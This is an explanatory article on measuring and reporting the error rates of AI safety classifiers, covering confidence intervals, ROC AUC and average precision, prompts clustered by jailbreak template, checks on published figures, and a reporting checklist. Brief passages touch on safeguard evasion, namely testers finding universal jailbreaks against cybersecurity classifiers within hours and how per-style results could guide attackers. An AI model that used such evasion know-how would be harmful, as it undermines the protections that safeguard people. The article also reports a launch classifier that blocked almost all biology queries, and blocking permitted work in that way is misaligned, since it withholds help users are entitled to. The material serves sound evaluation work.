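The 95% Wilson interval contains every true proportion that would put the observed proportion within 1.96 standard errors of it. Its centre is the observed proportion after adding about two successes and two failures to the data, so the centre is never exactly 0 or 1.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives an example with 2,000 texts, of which 300 are positive. The classifier finds 264 of them, a recall of 0.88. The Wilson interval is 0.838 to 0.912 and the Wald interval is 0.843 to 0.917. Both are calculated from the 300 positive texts, not all 2,000. With 30 positive texts and the same recall, the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955, while the Wald interval has an upper limit of 0.996.

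An observed FPR of 1% has a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 5.4% with 100 benign items, 0.5% to 1.8% with 1,000 and 0.8% to 1.2% with 10,000. Even with 1,000 benign items, precision in real traffic could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.14 if recall is 0.90 and one item in 1,000 is harmful.

Results for single benchmarks are often this imprecise. Hu's *Safety-Flag* has 200 items per benchmark. If half of them are benign, an FPR of 3% means three false alarms and has a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 8.5%.

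The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Brown and colleagues consider it too wide for ordinary use, but a developer who promises that an FPR is below some limit may still want that guarantee. The limits in the table above are the one-sided version of this interval. For no false alarms in 40 examples, the two-sided Wilson interval runs from 0 to 8.8%, so its upper end is similar to the table's limit.

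### The standard error of ROC AUC

ROC AUC uses both classes, and its precision depends on both counts. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that needs only the AUC, A, and the numbers of harmful and benign items, h and b:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (h − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (b − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (hb)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful items both score above one random benign item, and Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful item scores above two random benign ones. The formula includes them because the harmful-benign pairs aren't independent. One badly scored benign item can put dozens of pairs in the wrong order. If the scores follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

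For an AUC of 0.95 with 109 harmful and 40 benign items, Q₁ is 0.9048 and Q₂ is 0.9256. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.0475, 0.2443 and 0.9025. Their sum divided by 4,360 pairs is 0.000274. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.017, and the 95% interval is about 0.92 to 0.98. Using 400 benign items instead of 40 would reduce the standard error only to 0.015, because there would still be only 109 harmful ones.

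Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions made little difference in the cases they tried, but it can make a large difference for classifiers that fail at low FPRs. In the earlier example, 1% of benign prompts score above every harmful prompt and the rest score below them all, which gives an AUC of 0.99. With 109 harmful and 40 benign prompts, the formula gives a standard error of 0.007. The true standard error is 0.016, more than twice as large, because each high-scoring benign prompt among the 40 lowers the measured AUC by 0.025.

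An evaluator who has the scores doesn't need to assume a shape for their distribution. Hanley and McNeil also show how to calculate Q₁ and Q₂ directly from the data, and the *roctab* command in the statistics program Stata uses a later method by DeLong and colleagues by default.

Symmetric intervals also become misleading when the AUC is near 1. For an AUC of 0.99 and a standard error of 0.007, the upper end is 1.004, but an AUC can't exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil's simulated AUCs were skewed towards 0.5, increasingly so as the true AUC approached 1, so the lower end of the interval should be further from the estimate than the upper end.

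### Average precision with few harmful items

When a test set has few harmful items, a single benign item near the top of the ranking can lower AP a lot. Suppose a classifier ranks five harmful items above all the benign ones, so AP is 1. If one benign item moves to the top, the precision at the five harmful items becomes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, and AP falls to 0.71. With 100 harmful items, the same mistake lowers AP only to 0.958. In both cases, ROC AUC falls by 1 divided by the number of benign items.

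Evaluators often use the bootstrap to get an interval for AP. They draw items at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. They calculate AP on the new set, repeat the process 1,000 times or more, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, advise drawing harmful and benign items separately, which keeps the prevalence the same in every new set. Otherwise, changes in prevalence would shift AP's chance level and add to the variation in AP.

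The bootstrap only resamples items already in the test set. If every harmful item in a small test set outranks every benign one, AP is 1 in every resample and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Anglin found that the basic bootstrap was among the least accurate methods in simulations with small samples. For F1, which has no simple formula for its interval, Anglin suggests adding one or two invented items to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling.

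Boyd and colleagues recommend two simpler intervals. One treats AP as a proportion and applies the Wald formula, with n equal to the number of harmful items. The other is calculated on the log-odds scale, where the standard error is 1 / √(n × AP × (1 − AP)), and its endpoints are then converted back so that they stay between 0 and 1. For an AP of 0.80 with 20 harmful items, the Wald interval is 0.62 to 0.98 and the log-odds interval is 0.57 to 0.92. With 200 harmful items, the Wald interval narrows to 0.74 to 0.86.

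Neither formula includes the number of benign items. That is reasonable when benign items are plentiful, but both intervals may be too narrow for a test set like Akinrele and Gowda's, where benign prompts are the smaller class.

Having few harmful items can also bias AP. Boyd and colleagues ran simulations in which a tenth of the items were positive. With only ten positive items, most estimators of the area under the precision-recall curve, including AP, tended to be too high.

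### Two classifiers on the same items

Hanley and McNeil calculated how many items it takes to compare two classifiers when each has its own test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95, each set needs 228 harmful and 228 benign items. Detecting a difference between 0.95 and 0.975 with the same probability takes 457 of each per set.

Testing both classifiers on the same items usually takes fewer, because an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), uses the correlation r between the two AUCs to reduce the standard error of their difference:

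SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If both standard errors are 0.017, the standard error of the difference is 0.024 for separate test sets and 0.015 for a shared test set with a correlation of 0.6. For AP, an evaluator can bootstrap the difference by calculating both APs on each resampled test set.

For decisions at a threshold, McNemar's test compares two classifiers using only the items on which exactly one of them is right. Suppose classifier A gets 190 of 200 items right and classifier B gets 184. Their Wilson intervals, 0.910 to 0.973 and 0.874 to 0.950, overlap considerably. But if A is right on every item that B gets right and on six more, the disagreements split 6 to 0. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 3% of the time. If instead A alone is right on 14 items and B alone on 8, the totals are still 190 and 184,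 but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

A reader therefore can't tell from two published accuracies whether the difference is real. That requires both classifiers' decisions on each item, or at least the number of disagreements in each direction. Running the test separately on harmful and benign items also helps, since A might have better recall but a worse FPR.

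### Many prompts from one template

All the calculations so far assume that items are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption, because developers produce many prompts by inserting different requests into one jailbreak template or by rewording a single request. If a classifier recognises the template, it may catch every prompt made from it. The effective number of items is then smaller than the number of prompts:

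effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of prompts from the same template. If a test has 1,000 attack prompts, 50 from each of 20 templates, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of prompts to about 170, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 39. If the classifier catches either all or none of the prompts from each template, the effective number is 20.

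For a recall of 0.90, the Wilson interval is 0.88 to 0.92 with 1,000 independent attacks and 0.77 to 0.96 with 39. Tehabsim and colleagues' 500 variations on one request come close to counting as a single independent attack, because one detector missed or caught nearly all of them together.

The same problem affects FPR when benign items come from a few users or conversations. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent messages, the upper limit on its FPR is 0.1%. If the messages instead came from 30 users, and each user's messages were either all flagged or all passed, the limit would be 9.5%.

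Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, illustrate the effect with an invented dataset of 700 segments from ten people. The classifier is right on 85.7% of the segments. Treating the segments as independent gives an interval of 82.9% to 88.1%, while a bootstrap that resamples people, keeping all of each person's segments together, gives 67.7% to 91.6%. Three people with many segments largely determine the overall accuracy, and the average accuracy per person is 69.1%.

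For safety tests, the evaluator would draw whole templates or conversations in the same way. Anglin compared this cluster bootstrap with a hierarchical one, which draws groups first and then items within each. In simulations of texts grouped by author, the hierarchical version was more accurate when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few. Neither version can make up for having very few templates, and a new template would narrow the interval more than another 50 prompts from an old one.

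### Recovering the counts from a published table

Many papers give the total number of items, N, but not the number in each class. A reader can often work it out from the accuracy a, precision p and recall r. Let π be the prevalence. Missed harmful items make up π(1 − r) of all items. True positives make up πr, and there are (1 − p)/p false positives for each of them, so false positives make up πr(1 − p)/p. These two kinds of mistake add up to 1 − a, which gives

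π = (1 − a) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p].

For an accuracy of 0.95, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.90, the prevalence is 0.05 / (0.10 + 0.225), or 15.4%. The FPR is then 0.154 × 0.225 / 0.846, or 4.1%. If the test set has 1,000 items, the recall is measured on only about 154 harmful ones, and its Wilson interval is 0.84 to 0.94.

If the three figures are correct to two decimals, rounding means the prevalence could be anywhere from 13.4% to 17.5%. With three decimals, the range would be about a tenth as wide.

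The model card for NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, an open detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, is good to check because it also reports N and FPR. Four of its nine benchmarks contain both attacks and benign prompts. The table below uses the formulas above to calculate the share of attacks and the FPR.

| Benchmark | N | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of attacks | Calculated FPR | Reported FPR |
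|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Labs | 2,101 | 85.6% | 89.5% | 80.6% | 49.9% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Rogue Security | 5,000 | 69.3% | 58.7% | 78.6% | 40.0% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| SPML | 16,012 | 78.2% | 80.5% | 95.2% | 78.2% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Safe Guard | 2,049 | 81.5% | 65.7% | 86.6% | 31.6% | 20.9% | 20.9% |

Three of the calculated FPRs match the reported ones exactly. The SPML figures differ by half a percentage point, which rounding can explain. A precision of 80.53%, which also rounds to 80.5%, would give an FPR of 83.4%.

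On SPML, the detector's accuracy and the recovered prevalence of attacks are both 78.2%, so flagging every prompt as an attack would have been about as accurate. For Rogue Security, counts of 2,000 attacks, 3,000 benign prompts, 1,572 true positives and 1,107 false positives reproduce every figure in the row.

The counts also let a reader check whether a poor result might be due to chance. NeuralTrust set the threshold for an FPR of at most 1% on validation data. On S-Labs, which has about 1,050 benign prompts, the FPR was 9.4%, with a Wilson interval of 7.8% to 11.3%. Chance can't account for the difference between 1% and 9.4%, so the benign prompts in S-Labs must differ from those in the validation data.

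The other five benchmarks each contain only one class. Four have only attacks, so their precision is automatically 100%. Their recalls are similar, from 91.6% to 95.7%, but are calculated from very different numbers of prompts. The 92.0% on Gandalf comes from 112 attacks and has an interval of 85% to 96%, while the 91.6% on HackAPrompt comes from 6,576. The fifth, NotInject, has 339 benign prompts and an FPR of 33.9%, with an interval of 29% to 39%.

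### When the figures don't fit together

If the class counts are known, readers can run a stricter check. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, search for whole numbers of true positives and true negatives that reproduce every reported score within rounding. Their software package, *mlscorecheck* (2023), takes as input the scores, how they were rounded and a description of the test. In one example with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, only two pairs of counts fit the three reported scores, and none fit if the accuracy is changed from 0.6801 to 0.6811.

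An example by Baygin and colleagues shows why such errors are hard to see. For a test with 50 positive and 150 negative cases, the reported recall is 0.8400, the specificity is 0.9400 and the accuracy is 0.9133. All three look plausible, but the recall and specificity imply 42 and 141 correct decisions, so the accuracy must be 183/200, or 0.9150.

Averaging over datasets is a common innocent explanation for a mismatch, because the average of several precisions is generally not the precision of the combined data. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on two datasets of 1,000 items each, the first with 500 harmful items and the second with 100. Its accuracy is 0.90 on both, but its precision is 0.90 on the first and 0.50 on the second. The averages are 0.90 for accuracy, 0.70 for precision and 0.90 for recall. Putting these into the formula gives a prevalence of 20.6%,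 although 30% of the 2,000 items are harmful.

Averaging scores over cross-validation folds, where each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, causes the same problem. Baygin and colleagues tested correct fold averages as if they came from a single confusion matrix, and *mlscorecheck* reported them as inconsistent. When they gave the tool the correct fold structure, the scores passed.

Dropped outputs can also shift the result. If a guard model gives no readable answer for 60 of 500 harmful prompts and the evaluator excludes them, a test with 500 benign prompts will appear to have a prevalence of 46.8% instead of 50%. Recall may then be too high, because the classifier didn't flag the missing prompts. A similar shift appears if the evaluator calculates accuracy on the full test set but precision and recall on a subset.

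Fazekas and Kovács stress that their test involves no statistical uncertainty. If no counts fit the reported scores, either a score or the assumed description of the evaluation is wrong. The test doesn't show which, so the next step is to ask the authors for the confusion matrix.

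## What should a fair report of a safety classifier contain?

A fair report states how many harmful and benign items the classifier flagged and allowed, at what threshold, and how the developer chose that threshold and labelled the items. Readers can use the counts to estimate the precision to expect in their own traffic. The report must also give ROC AUC, AP and recall at other FPRs, because readers can't calculate these without the classifier's scores. Some prominent reports give only the missed harm or only the false alarms.

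### Reports from 2022 to 2024

The first reports on classifiers for language models favoured AUPRC. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the AUPRC of OpenAI's moderation model for each of eight content categories. For self-harm, it was 0.807 on a test set of 1,680 examples drawn from public data. In a sample of real user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm. At that rate, the test set would contain fewer than one self-harm example on average. The actual share of self-harm examples must have been far higher, so the AUPRC in real traffic could be much lower.

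Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) also used AUPRC in *Llama Guard*. They set aside a random quarter of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for testing. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, which leaves about 22 for the test. An AP of 0.80 on 20 harmful items has an interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.92, so the result for that category is too imprecise to be very informative.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared moderation tools by F1. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports AUPRC and "optimal F1", the F1 at the best threshold, for models that output probabilities, and ordinary F1 for models that output only labels. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beat WildGuard by an average of 4.3 points of F1 over two public benchmarks, but part of that lead may come from the choice of threshold, because WildGuard had no threshold to optimise.

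### Reports in 2026

Recent papers vary widely in the metrics they report. *UniGuard* (2026) mainly uses F1 and expected calibration error, neither of which measures how often the classifier flags benign content. *TWGuard* gives precision, recall, F1, FPR and AUPRC. It includes FPR because its developers found in deployment that false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six published defences and found a usable FPR for only three. Those three rates are hard to compare because one depends on a threshold, another on the underlying model and the third on which protections were switched on.

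Artificial Analysis tested guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own models are in the ranking, but says it did the analysis independently. Its *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports average F1 over three datasets first, then recall and specificity (1 − FPR) separately. The average gives XSTest's 450 prompts the same weight as ToxicChat's 5,083. It also mixes F1 scores with very different baselines. About 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.13 there. On XSTest, where 200 prompts are unsafe, the same filter would score 0.62.

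Artificial Analysis published the size of each dataset and every prompt it used. The prompts matter because some guard models need a written policy. For ShieldGemma, Artificial Analysis wrote a policy that covers more than the model's four advertised categories. The result therefore describes ShieldGemma with that policy and might differ with another.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) covers only one kind of classifier mistake. At launch, Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. The report announces a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic gives no recall for either version and says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content.

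The 85% is not a reduction in the FPR either, because fallbacks include requests that Anthropic still intends to block, such as those about virology and molecular design. If traffic stayed the same and these requests made up more than 15% of the old fallbacks, the new classifier misses some that the old one caught. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better discrimination between benign and dual-use queries, which is plausible, but readers would need recall before and after the change to tell how much came from discrimination and how much from leniency.

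OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has the opposite gap: it reports only recall for the system that monitors conversations, 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, on deliberately difficult examples. The card also states that the largest model's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Recall can rise tenfold only if it was 10% or less before, so unless harmful traffic grew a lot, much of the increase probably came from a broader policy or from false alarms. An FPR on ordinary traffic would help separate these explanations.

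### What to include

The table lists what a fair report should contain and the mistake that each item helps readers avoid.

| Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm, who labelled the items and how often they agreed | Treating a difference in policy as a classifier error |
| Sources of the items and the number in each class | Assuming that a large total makes both recall and FPR precise |
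| Separate data for training, setting the threshold and testing | Expecting results on familiar data to hold on new data |
| The threshold and the rule used to set it | Crediting the classifier with gains from a threshold chosen on the test set |
| The four confusion counts | Overlooking many misses or false alarms behind a high accuracy or F1 |
| Recall at stated low FPRs | Assuming that a high ROC AUC means good detection at a usable threshold |
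| ROC AUC and AP, with the test prevalence | Reading a high AP as impressive when most test items are harmful |
| Intervals | Ranking classifiers by a difference that chance could explain |
| Precision at the expected real prevalence | Expecting the test set's precision in use |
| Results by harm type, language and hard benign set | Assuming that the average holds for every group |
| The number of invalid outputs and how the evaluator counted them | Overlooking failures that the evaluator excluded |

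Few reports contain everything on this list. For example, Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 gives recall at 1% FPR but not the number of benign prompts used to measure the FPR.

### Labels and test data

Rao and colleagues describe their labelling in enough detail for readers to judge it. Three annotators labelled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the response was. The researchers used the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. Dropping these items probably removed some of the hardest cases.

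They then ran GPT-4 on the test set and checked the items on which it disagreed with the label. Whenever this check flips a label between harmful and benign, it turns a GPT-4 error into a correct answer. GPT-4 is also one of the classifiers in their comparison, so the check may have raised its score slightly relative to the others. WildGuard also had an advantage, because its developers used the same methods to generate its training prompts and the test prompts. They also tested it on ten public benchmarks, where this advantage should be smaller.

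The choice of negatives can also inflate a classifier's scores. Inan and colleagues tested commercial moderation tools on single categories, such as violence, and removed harmful items from the other categories instead of counting them as negatives. They warn that this may remove hard negatives and produce optimistic results. They also chose one competing classifier's threshold on the same dataset they tested it on, which favours that classifier. Both choices put their own model at a disadvantage, but they also make the competitors look better than they should to a reader who wants to use one.

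A test set needs benign items to measure false alarms. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tests classifiers on four sets of prompts, and only one, with 600 prompts, is benign. According to the paper, the other three would give an FPR of zero by definition. The paper reports a confusion matrix and bootstrap intervals, and does not rank models whose intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because a paired test on the same items can sometimes detect a difference even when the intervals overlap.

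A report should also separate results by type of content. *TRACE* gives the FPR and miss rate for each of prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, so an operator who filters only responses can look at just those rates.

### Counts, prevalence and invalid outputs

Reporting confusion counts helps prevent errors in the published rates. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* re-examined 21 published configurations of DonkeyRail, a guardrail that compares texts for similarity. The published FPR and recall came from interpolating between points on the ROC curve rather than applying the threshold to the scores. Applying the threshold directly changed the FPR in 19 configurations and at least one of the two rates in all 21. Counting the flagged items at the threshold would have avoided the error, because both rates can be calculated directly from the counts.

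Counts also let readers recalculate precision for their own prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), on datasets that researchers build by running a detector, proposes a reporting protocol that includes prevalence, recall and FPR. It argues that precision alone doesn't show which of these has changed. It also argues that a precision figure measured at one prevalence shouldn't be used at another, and that validation at high prevalence provides almost no evidence about the FPR.

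Guard models that write their answers as text sometimes produce unusable output. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) calculates its metrics over valid records only. This rule is clear, but readers also need the number of invalid records in each class. *RePolicy* (2026) calculates its metrics only after the predictions pass completeness checks, and its software keeps the confusion counts for auditing.

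When a classifier's output is invalid, the deployed system still either blocks the item or lets it through. The fairest treatment is to count the output as whichever decision the system would make. If the system would let the item through, an invalid output on a harmful item counts as a miss.

### Medical reporting guidelines

Medicine has had checklists for this kind of report for years. Under STARD, the guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should publish a table of test results against true diagnoses, with confidence intervals, and state how they handled inconclusive results and whether they fixed each cut-off in advance. STARD-AI extends the guideline to AI systems and adds items on datasets and fairness. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for prediction models, calls for reporting performance in key subgroups as well as overall.

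These guidelines cover most of the items in the table, and developers of safety classifiers could adopt much of their content unchanged. But attackers adapt to a safety classifier, whereas a disease doesn't change in response to a test. A safety report should therefore also describe what happened when skilled people tried to get past the classifier, and how much access and time they had.

OpenAI does report this for GPT-5.6. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks (methods that work across many prohibited requests) for the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could see the exact policy wording and the classifier's labels, which real attackers could not. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Readers could not have learned about these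 jailbreaks from a recall of 80.6% on a fixed set of examples.

### A worked report

Suppose a developer tests a prompt classifier on 2,000 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts that played no part in training. The developer set the threshold on separate validation data, aiming for an FPR of 0.5%. On the test set, the classifier catches 1,800 of the harmful prompts and raises 50 false alarms. The confusion counts are:

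| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Benign | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

These counts are enough to calculate all of the following figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1,800 / 2,000 | 0.900 |
| FPR | 50 / 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Accuracy | 11,750 / 12,000 | 0.979 |
| Precision on the test set | 1,800 / 1,850 | 0.973 |
| F1 | 3,600 / 3,850 | 0.935 |
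| Precision at 1% prevalence | 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00495) | 0.65 |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.004995) | 0.15 |

The 95% Wilson interval is 0.886 to 0.912 for recall and 0.38% to 0.66% for the FPR. At a recall of 0.90 and a prevalence of 0.1%, that range of FPRs gives a precision between 0.12 and 0.19. In a million prompts at that prevalence, the classifier would catch 900 harmful ones, miss 100 and raise about 5,000 false alarms. A buyer who saw only the test precision of 0.973 would expect about 25 false alarms alongside the 900 catches.

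The counts limit the ROC AUC to between 0.896 and 0.9995. At worst, the 50 false alarms score above every harmful prompt and the 200 missed prompts score below every benign one, so only 1,800 × 9,950 of the 20 million harmful-benign pairs are in the right order. At best, the only wrong pairs are those between the 200 missed prompts and the 50 false alarms. By the same reasoning, AP on this test set could be anywhere from 0.826 to 0.997.

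Recall at other FPRs is just as uncertain. At an FPR of 1% it must be at least 0.90, because lowering the threshold never reduces recall. At 0.1% it could be anything from 0 to 0.90. A buyer who can tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 benign prompts therefore needs the developer to report recall at that rate. Checking calibration also requires the classifier's scores.

The totals can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the benign prompts are hard prompts about security or medicine, and 40 of the 50 false alarms come from them. The FPR is then 4% on the hard prompts and 0.11% on the other 9,000. If an operator's benign traffic contains almost no hard prompts, precision at 0.1% prevalence would be about 0.45, three times the figure for the whole test set.

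Suppose 100 of the harmful prompts concern self-harm and the classifier catches 60 of them. Overall recall is still 0.90, but recall for self-harm is 0.60, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.69. An operator of a counselling service would care far more about the self-harm figure.

Invalid outputs could also change the result. If the classifier gave no readable answer for 100 of the 200 missed prompts, an evaluator who dropped them would report a recall of 1,800 / 1,900, or 0.947. The number of misses would appear to halve, although the system let through the same prompts.

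### Would a full report help attackers?

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its system card as a public summary of an internal report that also contains information that could help attackers. Results by type of attack are the clearest example. If a developer reported that its classifier caught only 11% of jailbreaks in a particular style, attackers would know which style to use.

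This concern doesn't apply to most of the list. The number of benign test items, the FPR and the intervals would not help anyone write a jailbreak. A numerical threshold would be of little use to an attacker who can't see the scores. OpenAI already publishes overall recall, which is probably more useful to attackers than the FPR because they can use it to estimate how many attempts they might need. Security therefore doesn't seem to explain why the FPR is missing.

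A developer can publish results for broad categories and share detailed results with outside testers. Four private testing organisations and the UK institute had privileged access to GPT-5.6's safeguards, including the reasoning of the monitor that makes the final decision. Outside testers with that access could also confirm the confusion counts without publishing the prompts.

### Private test sets

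Some of the most informative test sets can't be public. For privacy and legal reasons, Markov and colleagues could not share their test set of production traffic, so they reported results on public data instead. Their experiments show how different the two can be. A model trained on public data had an AUPRC of only 0.063 for self-harm on production traffic. Adding synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.621.

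Results on private data are useful even though outsiders can't reproduce them, but buyers shouldn't rely on them alone. A developer can report the same metrics for a private set and a public one, so that others can check the public results and see how far the two differ. If the developer also publishes the counts for the private set, readers can check the arithmetic, calculate intervals and estimate precision at their own prevalence.

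### A single number for buyers

A classifier that ignores its input can get a higher F1 than real models. This matters because buyers with dozens of products to compare understandably want one number, and F1 is a common choice. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives an example from R-Judge, a benchmark of AI agents' actions in which 52.7% of the items are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690, while five real models scored between 0.30 and 0.57.

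OpenAI's o3-mini correctly allowed 97% of the safe items and had an F1 of 0.702, which together imply a recall of about 0.56. It therefore caught over half of the unsafe items with few false alarms, but its F1 was almost the same as that of a rule that ignores the content.

A better metric would not fully solve the problem, because buyers have different traffic and weigh misses and false alarms differently. For example, in a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, a classifier with a recall of 0.95 and an FPR of 2% would miss 50 fewer harmful prompts than the classifier in the worked report but raise about 15,000 more false alarms. It is the better choice only for a buyer who considers a miss at least 300 times as bad as a false alarm.

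A buyer can still get a single number for each product by estimating the prevalence and how much worse a miss is than a false positive, then using both to calculate a weighted error rate. The developer needs to supply only recall and FPR, provided that both were measured at a threshold the buyer could use and on prompts like the buyer's own.
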